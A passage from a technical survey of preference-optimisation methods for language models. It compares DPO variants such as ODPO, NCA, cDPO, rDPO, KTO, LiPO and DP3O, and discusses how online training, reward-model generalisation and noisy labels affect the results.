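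The researchers trained GPT-2-large at many values of β and looked for the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL divergence. ODPO produced all of these models with 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. In a second test, on toxic prompts, ODPO nearly halved the toxicity of a 2.7-billion-parameter model with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely changed it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came much closer. Such a large change from 1,000 extra pairs suggests the DPO runs were unstable.

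Human scores gave a weaker result. On Reddit summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale, ODPO beat DPO in 48% to 62% of direct comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature, and in just under 54% on average. Each temperature was tested on only 100 prompts. The offset is also only appropriate if a given score gap means the same thing on every prompt. If a reward model's largest gaps contain its largest errors, ODPO gives those errors the most weight.

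#### Scores for several responses

Datasets such as UltraFeedback contain four scored responses per prompt, and the usual practice of reducing them to one pair discards two responses and all the scores. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, proposed two losses that use everything. Both begin by turning the scores of $K$ responses into shares that sum to 1, with a temperature $T$ that controls how strongly the best response dominates:

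$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[p_i\log\sigma(\hat r_i) + \tfrac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-\hat r_i)\Big]$$

InfoNCA solves a guessing problem in which one of the $K$ responses came from the optimal policy and the rest from the reference model. With two responses and $T$ close to zero, it becomes DPO. NCA looks at each response separately and asks which of the two models wrote it. Setting the derivative of its loss to zero gives each response a target implicit reward of $\log(K p_i)$. For four invented ratings and $T = 1$, the targets are:

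| Rating | Share | NCA's target for the implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% | +1.02 |
| 7 | 26% | +0.02 |
| 5 | 3% | −1.98 |
| 4 | 1% | −2.98 |

The differences between these targets match the differences between the ratings. InfoNCA determines only the differences between the implicit rewards, so all four could fall by the same amount without raising its loss. NCA also determines their absolute level, which counteracts likelihood displacement.

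Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, DPO scored 7.34, NCA 7.52 and InfoNCA 7.63. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to four raised the average result of the new losses from 81.9 to 83.5 on a 100-point scale. The extra responses may matter more than the sizes of the scores. Chen and colleagues also ran DPO on three pairs per prompt, matching the best response with each of the others. Human raters preferred the result to ordinary DPO 58.1% of the time, compared with 56.9% for InfoNCA and 59.4% for NCA.

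NCA had a larger advantage on UltraInteract, a dataset of paired solutions to reasoning problems. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the larger of two SFT models scored 56.3 before preference training, 50.1 after DPO and 57.9 after NCA. The smaller model scored 24.5 before, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA, but most of NCA's lead over DPO on this model came from two sets of simple arithmetic problems. The UltraInteract pairs had no scores, so NCA's advantage came from fixing the level of each implicit reward.

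### How far should training trust the label?

A pair that always carries the same label has no finite target in DPO, because a larger margin always lowers the loss. Mitchell (2023) proposed *conservative DPO*, or cDPO, which assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε. Its loss is a weighted average of the DPO loss for the label as given and the loss for the reversed label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

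where $m$ is the margin. This is *label smoothing*, a standard way to stop a classifier becoming overconfident. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε, so with a 10% flip rate training stops at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. That is still a long way from the reference model if β is small. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion, compared with only 81 at β = 0.5.

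Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, argue that smoothing biases the result. Suppose everyone truly prefers A to B, but 10% of a large number of labels are accidentally reversed. Ordinary DPO already settles at ln 9, because A wins 90% of the recorded comparisons. Smoothing lowers the target again, to about 1.5, and so moves it further from the true preference. Their alternative, rDPO, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

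$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

When a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, the average of this loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. The extra terms from correct and flipped labels cancel. The two methods therefore change the push on a pair in opposite directions, as these gradient weights for ε = 0.1 show (each is then multiplied by β):

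| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 1.025 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 2.2 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.143 |

Once the margin exceeds 2.2, cDPO reduces it, while rDPO keeps increasing it. rDPO works if the model learns general patterns, because right labels outnumber wrong ones, even though wrong labels produce larger updates. But a model that can memorise individual pairs could lower the rDPO loss without limit.

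In a test on film reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in a clean dataset. After 1,000 steps, rDPO on the noisy data had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on the clean data. On the noisy data, DPO reached 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. On HH-RLHF, with ε set to 0.1, DPO improved a Llama-2-7B model's win rate by 46%, cDPO by 39% and rDPO by 51%. The film-review test suits rDPO unusually well, since the errors were random and the researchers knew their rate. They estimate that rDPO needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels, or about 1.6 times as many at 10% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

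Noise does less harm when the preferred and rejected behaviours are more distinct. Im and Li proved that, with enough data and clearly separated preferences, a model can still rank new pairs almost perfectly when nearly 50% of the training labels are randomly flipped. When preferences overlap, accuracy falls at much lower flip rates. Their theory covers several pairwise losses, and their tests with Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern. However, they analyse single-token responses and measure how well the model ranks them, which is much easier than writing a good answer. *ROPO* cites a finding from another setting that a 10% increase in the noise rate can reduce DPO's win rate by 30%.

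### What if neither response is better?

Developers often discard pairs of responses that are close in quality. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) keep these pairs and use two older extensions of the Bradley-Terry model that allow ties.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a judge can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold $a$. With margin $m$, the probabilities are

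$$p(\text{win}) = \sigma(m-a), \qquad p(\text{tie}) = (e^{2a}-1)\,\sigma(m-a)\,\sigma(-m-a)$$

Davidson's model, from 1970, keeps the Bradley-Terry odds between a win and a loss, and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two:

$$p(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}+2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad p(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-m/2}\,p(\text{win})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled outcome. The researchers set $a = \ln 3$ and ν = 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. At a margin of 2, Rao and Kupper's model predicts a win with probability 71% and a tie with probability 25%, while Davidson's predicts 53% and 39%. For a clear win, Rao and Kupper's loss is the same as ODPO with a fixed offset. For a tie, minimising either loss moves the margin towards zero.

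To test these losses on translation, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with an automatic measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation labelled as chosen, made the results worse. With either tie model, the results were about as good as those of DPO on clear pairs alone, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model. A summarisation test showed the same pattern.

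DPO trained only on clear pairs produced large margins on unseen ties, where the margins should have been close to zero. At β = 0.1, their standard deviation was 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. As in Moya and colleagues' tie training, the benefit depends on a tie meaning equal quality. If an annotator marks a tie because the question was too difficult to judge, the same loss trains the model to ignore a real difference.

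### Can a label apply to a single response?

Users of a chatbot often click thumbs up or thumbs down on one answer and never see an alternative. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), can train on such labels. It draws on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. The loss for a response with implicit reward $\hat r$ is

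$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\hat r - \beta z_0)\big] & \text{if the response is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta z_0 - \hat r)\big] & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. A good response counts as a gain only if its log-ratio is above this average drift. Crudely pushing up the probability of good examples therefore doesn't improve the policy's score, because $z_0$ rises as well. Computing $z_0$ exactly would take many new samples. *SLIME* (2026) describes how KTO instead estimates it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. This estimate is biased, but Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that people's reference points are too, because people compare an answer with whatever examples come easily to mind.

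*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that, in prospect theory's terms, β controls risk aversion, and the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ control how much gains and losses matter. The weights also let a developer compensate for having many more bad examples than good ones.

Labels that strongly contradict the current policy have much less effect in KTO than in DPO. KTO's gradient weight is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is largest near the reference point and small far from it on either side. For a response labelled good whose implicit reward is 4 below the reference point, the weight is 0.018β, whereas DPO gives a pair with a margin of −4 a weight of 0.98β. KTO's small weight limits the effect of wrong labels but may also stop the model learning from difficult examples.

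*SLIME* describes KTO as matching or exceeding DPO even without paired data. But in *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report that KTO's length-controlled win rate was 0.7 to 5.3 points below DPO's on all four models they compared. Those models were trained on data that came in pairs, though, so using KTO meant discarding useful information. KTO's main advantage is with unpaired feedback, provided that users have roughly the same standard for a good answer. Without a shared standard, one person may give a thumbs up to an answer that another would give a thumbs down, whereas a comparison applies the same person's standard to both responses.

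### What does a ranking add?

An annotator who has read a long prompt can rank several responses with little extra reading. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such rankings by treating them as a series of choices, first the best of all the responses, then the best of the remainder, and so on. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{e^{\hat r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{\hat r_j}}$$

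With two responses, this is the DPO loss. If three responses, labelled from best to worst, have implicit rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the model gives the best response a 67% probability of ranking first. It then gives the second-best a 73% probability of ranking above the worst, so the whole ranking has a probability of 49%.

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, point out that a ranking still discards the size of each difference. Scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 give the same ranking as 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Their method, LiPO-λ, borrows a loss from search engines, which have to put the most relevant documents at the top of a list. It sums the DPO loss over all pairs in the list, giving each pair the weight

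$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{s_i}-2^{s_j}\big|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)}-\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

where $s$ is a response's score and τ is its current rank by implicit reward. The weight grows with the gap in scores, and mistakes near the top of the list count more than mistakes near the bottom. For responses in the same positions, the pair with scores of 0.99 and 0.01 gets 50 times the weight of the pair with 0.51 and 0.49.

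Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from a 770-million-parameter model. An 11-billion-parameter reward model compared every pair, and each response's score was its average probability of winning. Their method, LiPO-λ, did better than DPO on summarisation and dialogue, and its results improved steadily as the lists became longer. DPO also benefited from longer lists, so, as with NCA, part of the gain comes from having more responses. They used the same reward model to choose which checkpoint to keep from each run, so the results depend heavily on that model.

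Errors are harder to correct in rankings than in pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues extend rDPO to rankings by assuming that a mistake is equally likely to produce any other order. An exact correction takes a lot of computation, because eight responses have 40,320 possible orders. The assumption also seems unrealistic, since an annotator who makes a mistake is probably more likely to swap two neighbouring responses than to reverse the list.

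### Which part of the response earned the label?

A long mathematical solution may contain one wrong step, yet DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected solution. *Step-level* pairs locate the error. Both responses share the prompt and the correct steps up to that point, and the pair consists of a correct next step and an incorrect one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(s_w\mid x, s_{<k}) - \hat r(s_l\mid x, s_{<k})\big)$$

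Here $s_{<k}$ is the shared text before step $k$. Its probability cancels from the margin, so training neither rewards nor penalises it. The label now records where the first error is as well as which response won, so the labeller must be able to find that error. Finding it is much harder than checking a final answer, and some steps are wrong only because of what comes later.

Token-level methods go further, usually without asking the labeller for anything more. TDPO measures drift from the reference model at each token and uses the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the policy's. Other methods ask a stronger model to mark the important tokens or train a separate model to find them. ConfPO uses the policy's own probabilities. In its DPO version, the implicit reward includes only tokens whose probability is at or below the response's average:

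$$\hat r = \beta\sum_{t\,:\,p_t\,\le\,\bar p}\big(\log p_t - \log q_t\big)$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to token $t$ in context, and $\bar p$ is the average of $p_t$ over the response. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, the model has to put five numbers in descending order. The first digit of "22" is a real decision, while the second is easy to predict once the first is there. ConfPO keeps the first and can skip the second.

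ConfPO kept about 40% of tokens at the start of training and just under half by the end. It raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 18.1 to 23.3 for a Mistral model and from 25.4 to 29.4 for a Llama model. The DPO figures came from another team's published checkpoints, so some of the gain may come from different training settings. The researchers also tested ConfPO with SimPO, a DPO variant that has no reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of the response. They retrained this baseline themselves, and the gains were smaller, between 0.3 and 2.1 points. Choosing the same share of tokens at random made SimPO worse, which is good evidence that the choice of tokens matters.

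ConfPO still relies on the important tokens being the uncertain ones. If a model gives high probability to the false words in a common misconception, ConfPO would tend to leave those words out of the loss, although someone marking the errors by hand would include them.

### What if the annotators disagree for good reasons?

Every method for correcting noise assumes that a pair has a right answer. Suppose instead that 60% of people prefer a blunt medical answer and 40% prefer a gentler one. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, DPO's target margin is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the blunt answer by $1.5^{10}$, about 58, so it chooses that answer over the gentler one 98% of the time. The policy matches the 60-40 split only at β = 1. A small majority can therefore determine almost every answer, even though DPO has fitted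 the split in preferences correctly.

Noise correction makes this worse. If a developer sets rDPO's flip rate to 40% to match a 40% minority, the method treats all of the minority's labels as errors and trains the policy as if the preference were unanimous.

*RE-PO* (2025) corrects labels more selectively by estimating how reliable each annotator is. For each label, it uses the current policy and the annotator's record to compute the probability $w$ that the label is correct. It then gives the label a weight of $w$ and the reversed label a weight of 1 − $w$, so training mostly follows the reversed label when $w$ is close to 0. Under idealised assumptions, the method recovers each annotator's true reliability. It can fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, because it may then give high weights to incorrect labels.

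The approach suits the problems that *RE-PO* lists, such as inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and careless or hostile annotators. But an annotator with unusual but sincere preferences also often disagrees with the model, and the method could wrongly treat that person as unreliable.

Other methods use disagreement among annotators as information. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe EM-DPO, which estimates what types of preference exist among the annotators and learns a separate policy for each. MinMax-DPO then looks for a single policy that minimises the worst-off group's loss relative to that group's ideal policy. Group robust preference optimisation also prioritises the group with the highest training loss. GDPO first has the model predict how beliefs are distributed among people, then trains it to give the answer that fits a stated belief.

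These methods handle fairness differently. Protecting the worst-off group may give the majority an answer it likes less, and a very small group with extreme preferences could strongly influence the result. Separate policies avoid this compromise, but the developer then has to know which policy a given user would want.

These methods all need more information than which response won. If annotators split 60-40 on a pair, they could be two groups with settled preferences or one group that makes many mistakes. Several labels from each annotator, or a record of which group each belongs to, can help distinguish the two cases. A dataset that stores only the majority's choice lacks this information.

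## Why does generating new responses during training help, and can a fixed dataset catch up?

In offline DPO, even detailed preference labels describe only responses collected before training began. Iterative and online methods instead label new responses from the current model, and they usually produce better models than offline DPO. Researchers disagree about why, and the answer determines whether a developer can get the same benefit from a fixed dataset at lower cost.

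### How large is the gap?

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline training when both have the same information. In place of human judges, an 11-billion-parameter preference model labelled the pairs in four public datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those pairs. The online method first used the pairs to train a second preference model, the same size as the policy, which then labelled new responses throughout training. Both methods used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin.

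Online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. Its lead was clearest on summarisation and helpfulness. Both methods over-optimised, with win rates that rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the SFT model. Better tuning can't explain online training's lead, because the researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

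The gap between DPO on fresh samples and offline DPO depends on how often the reference model already writes the kind of response the reward favours. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with artificial rewards based on length. DPO on fresh samples did much better than offline DPO when the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference model rarely wrote. The two methods did about equally well when the reward favoured responses near the dataset's average of 203 tokens, which the reference model wrote often.

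Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested training setups ranging from offline to online. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept a separate copy of the policy to generate responses. They updated this copy after every training step in online DPO, and every 5, 10 or 100 steps in *semi-online* DPO. In offline DPO they never updated it, so all responses came from the starting model.

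They ran this test on two tasks. For mathematics, a program compared final answers with known solutions, and each pair consisted of a random correct response and a random incorrect one. For chat, they took 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. They also tested GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates:

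| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
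| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, updating the response-generating copy of the model every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. Less frequent updates let a developer generate responses in parallel with training instead of waiting for each update. On chat, an interval of 100 steps made training unstable, but intervals of 5 and 10 steps gave most or all of the online gain on AlpacaEval 2. The online lead over offline DPO was 30 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 12 on Arena-Hard, so its size depends heavily on the benchmark.

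Online training also had unintended effects. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and mathematics together avoided this drop, scoring 57.3 on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard. Chat responses grew longer because the reward model tended to score longer responses higher. In mathematics, the model's next-token predictions became much less varied in every online and semi-online run. In some runs, responses also became very short, and accuracy fell as they did.

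### Fresh responses show the model its current mistakes

One explanation for the online advantage is coverage. A fixed dataset may contain few responses like the best ones the model could learn to write, but a model that keeps sampling can find them and make them more likely. This fits the length experiments of Tajwar and colleagues, where fresh samples helped when good responses were rare under the reference model.

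Tang and colleagues tested coverage directly by saving every pair from an online run, shuffling them, and using them as an offline dataset. Although this dataset had the same responses and labels as the online run, it gave little improvement over the original offline data on most tasks. It came close to online training only on general chat. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, and a small amount of shuffling did no harm. Good responses therefore need to appear in training when the policy is likely to generate something similar, not just somewhere in the dataset.

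Coverage may matter more for larger models. When Tang and colleagues increased the policy to 11 billion parameters, training on the shuffled data closed much of the gap on two of three tasks. Training on the original offline data caught up much more slowly.

High-quality responses didn't solve the problem either. When both responses in each pair came from the final online policy, which was far better than any offline one, offline training improved the SFT model only slightly. The improvement was larger when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model itself. This agrees with the delta learning experiments, in which pairs from two much stronger models made the student worse.

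The importance of timing suggests that fresh responses also help by letting the model correct its own errors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe the text written so far as the state from which the model chooses its next token. Each choice changes the next state, so a small slip can lead the model into text that no stored response contains. Suppose a model often drops a minus sign in the second line of a solution. Another model's solutions may never contain that slip, so they teach the model little about how to avoid it or recover from it. The model's own samples will often contain it. Once training has corrected the slip, new samples show the next most common mistake, while a fixed dataset still contains the old one.

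Lanchantin and colleagues' results are good evidence that generating new responses during training helps in itself. Their offline and online runs used the same answer checker or reward model, and the offline responses came from the starting model, so better labels or another model's writing style can't explain the gap. Updating every 100 steps also worked well, which suggests that, at least in mathematics, a model's mistakes change slowly enough for slightly old samples to remain useful.

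### How can a reward model help if it adds no information?

In many online experiments, a reward model learns from the same pairs that offline DPO uses and then labels the new responses. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that this method's success is puzzling, because passing data through a reward model can only lose information about people's preferences, and sampling from the policy can't create any. In principle, offline training on the original pairs should do at least as well.

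This argument limits the information in the data, but training methods can differ in how much of it they learn. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 70% of the time. The dataset records a single outcome for that pair, and DPO pushes the policy towards it as if the preference were certain. A reward model trained on thousands of similar pairs may estimate the true figure of 70%, using evidence that was already spread across the dataset. Relabelling each pair with its estimate lets the policy learn from that evidence.

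But DPO also trains on all the pairs, so its implicit reward could in theory reach the same estimate. Relabelling therefore helps only if an explicit reward model generalises better than an implicit one.

The evidence suggests that an explicit reward model often generalises better than the implicit one learned through DPO. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both on the same preference data, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, nearly a tie. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower.

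They then used each kind to label responses for iterative DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Offline DPO had raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 5.9 to 10.1. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9 with the explicit model's labels but only to 11.1 with the implicit model's. New responses therefore helped little when the policy itself labelled them.

#### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

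Explicit and implicit reward models can be almost identical except in how they compute the reward. An explicit reward model converts the network's *hidden representation* of a response, a list of numbers that captures much of its meaning, into a score. An implicit reward model computes the reward from the probability of each token in the response. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference in generalisation to how the reward is computed.

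Consider one training step on a pair whose chosen and rejected responses have hidden representations $h_w$ and $h_l$. If training changes only the final scoring layer, the explicit reward of some other response, with representation $h$, changes in proportion to

$$\langle h,\; h_w - h_l\rangle$$

This inner product is positive when the other response is more like the chosen one than the rejected one. A paraphrase of the chosen response will usually have a similar representation, so its reward rises too, even if it shares no words with the original.

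The implicit reward also depends on the exact tokens. Raising the probability of one token at a given position leaves less probability for the others. For example, if training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word of an answer, it may make "Certainly" less likely, which lowers the implicit reward of an equally good answer that begins with "Certainly".

To test this, Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with various statements. They wrote four responses that agreed, which were always the chosen ones, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. This is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the wrong paraphrase.

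That test was deliberately extreme, with only eight responses in training. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained six models on UltraFeedback and then paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The explicit models usually did better here too, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. Explicit rewards therefore have an advantage on familiar content in new words, which is much of what a policy produces when it samples new answers to similar prompts.

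A competing explanation is that an implicit reward model is harder to learn because the same network must also learn to write good responses. Swamy and colleagues similarly argue that online training succeeds because a reward model is often simpler to learn than a good policy, and reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that are best for some simple reward model.

Razin and colleagues show that an implicit reward model can learn to judge responses without learning to generate correct ones. It can separate correct responses from incorrect ones by a margin of δ while making correct responses at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times more likely. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a response with an initial probability of one in a trillion would remain extremely rare. They confirmed this on the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point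 once and returns to the start. The implicit model identified correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, but it couldn't produce a single correct route. The need to learn generation therefore can't be a general reason for poor implicit rewards, although the broader idea that simple reward models make a good policy easier to find could still be true.

### Distilling a reward model into a fixed dataset

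If a better judge accounts for much of the online advantage, a developer could train an explicit reward model once and use it to relabel the stored pairs, without generating anything. This is a form of *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Fisch and colleagues proposed such a method in 2024, called distilled DPO or d-DPO. It trains the policy's margin $m$ to match the difference between the reward model's scores:

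$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{d-DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(m - (r_w - r_l)\big)^2\Big]$$

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, use probabilities instead of scores. In their method, DP3O, the reward model first estimates the probability $\hat p$ that the response labelled as chosen is really the better one. The loss then mixes this estimate with the original label:

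$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[q\log\sigma(m) + (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

At α = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and at α = 0 it uses only the reward model's estimate. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = q. Suppose α is 0.5. If the reward model gives the chosen response a 70% chance of being better, q is 0.85 and the target margin is about 1.7. If it gives 30%, contradicting the label, q is 0.65 and the target margin falls to about 0.6. The formula resembles conservative DPO, except that the smoothing varies from pair to pair.

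With α = 0 and a Bradley-Terry reward model, DP3O and d-DPO have the same target margin but correct errors differently. In d-DPO, a margin that is 2 below its target gets the same push whatever the target is. In DP3O, the push is 0.46β if the target is 1 but only 0.016β if the target is 6, because margins of 4 and 6 both imply a near-certain preference. DP3O therefore puts less weight on matching very large score differences, which are often the least reliable.

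#### A controlled test

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on about 4,700 single-turn prompts from HH-RLHF. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for true preferences. It labelled the original pairs and evaluated the trained policies, but was not otherwise used in training. The policy and the explicit reward model both started from the same supervised fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B checkpoint. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each with a different third of the prompts and eight new responses per prompt, from which the explicit reward model picked the best and worst.

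The researchers also repeated the experiment after randomly reversing 30% or 45% of the labels. The win rates below are averages over two comparisons, one with the SFT model's responses and one with the dataset's chosen responses:

| Method | Original labels | 30% reversed | 45% reversed | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| d-DPO | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 | 1.54 |
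| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

With the original labels, DP3O closed half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO and took 42% less time than iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues call the two methods' performance comparable, but DP3O still scored 4.7 points lower. Most of that difference comes from the comparison with the dataset's chosen responses, which iterative DPO beat 61.1% of the time and DP3O 53.2%. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere that iterative methods may still perform better in some settings.

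d-DPO also learned from an explicit reward model but gained only 1.3 points, so a good reward model is not enough, and how the loss uses its output matters too. Softer labels alone don't explain DP3O's gain either, because conservative DPO, which smooths every label equally, scored only 54.7.

A further experiment helps separate the effect of fresh responses from that of the judge. When the policy's own implicit reward labelled the new responses, iterative DPO reached 66.8, 3.5 points above offline DPO. Switching to the explicit reward model added another 5.9 points, so the better judge contributed more than the fresh responses in this test. But the two also reinforce each other. Combining DP3O's loss with three rounds of fresh responses raised the score to 74.3, 6.3 points above DP3O on stored pairs.

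This is strong evidence that the judge matters, but it doesn't show that the judge is the main cause everywhere. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, offline DPO already had labels from an explicit reward model or an answer checker, and it still clearly lost. Tang and colleagues' shuffled dataset also had labels from an explicit model, and it rarely helped. They also found that offline policies that ranked stored pairs more accurately did not write better responses. Good judgment seems to help most when applied to responses the current policy would write.

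#### Is the explicit reward model inherently better?

Zhang and colleagues argue that explicit reward models are more accurate because they are less flexible. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the final layer has about 2,000 parameters if it produces an explicit score and about 103 million if it produces token probabilities. When they trained both kinds of model on preference pairs with random labels, DPO memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model's accuracy stayed close to chance.

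The result fits their argument, but it doesn't prove that the explicit model couldn't memorise the labels. Both kinds of model share a large network below the final layer, which has ample capacity to memorise them. An implicit reward adds up changes over hundreds of tokens, so the implicit model may have learned faster under the same settings. The main comparison has a related weakness, because the explicit reward model's learning rate was ten times the policy's, although the researchers describe the training settings as matched.

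The benefits were smaller in larger models trained on UltraFeedback. DP3O's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6 for Mistral-7B and 19.3 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 15.1 and 18.2 for DPO. The DPO figures came from another team's paper, so differences in training could explain part of the difference. Training the SFT models with DP3O also lowered their GSM8K scores, from 28.1 to 23.5 for Mistral and from 46.3 to 43.3 for Llama, although DPO lowered them further.

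#### When fresh responses make things worse

Noisy labels reversed the ranking of the methods. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO fell below DP3O and slightly below d-DPO. With 45% flipped, every offline method still matched or slightly beat the SFT model in direct comparison, but iterative DPO won only 17% of the time. Its average win rate also fell with each round, from 19.3 to 12.8 to 11.3.

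Iterative DPO is vulnerable to noisy labels because it keeps only the reward model's ranking of responses and discards its uncertainty. A reward model trained on very noisy labels may give one response a 51% chance of being better than another, and iterative DPO then trains on the pair as if the first were clearly better. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored of eight responses also makes it more likely that the chosen responses were scored wrongly. The next round starts from the policy that these errors made worse and uses the same reward model. DP3O is more robust because a probability near 50% sets a target margin near zero when α is small, and because its responses never change.

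## What keeps the trained model close to its starting point?

Iterative DPO's decline under noisy labels is an example of over-optimisation, and ordinary DPO is prone to it too. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained several models on UltraFeedback for multiple epochs (passes through the data). Each model's win rate over its own starting checkpoint rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply. Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest gave a worse checkpoint than the best one available.

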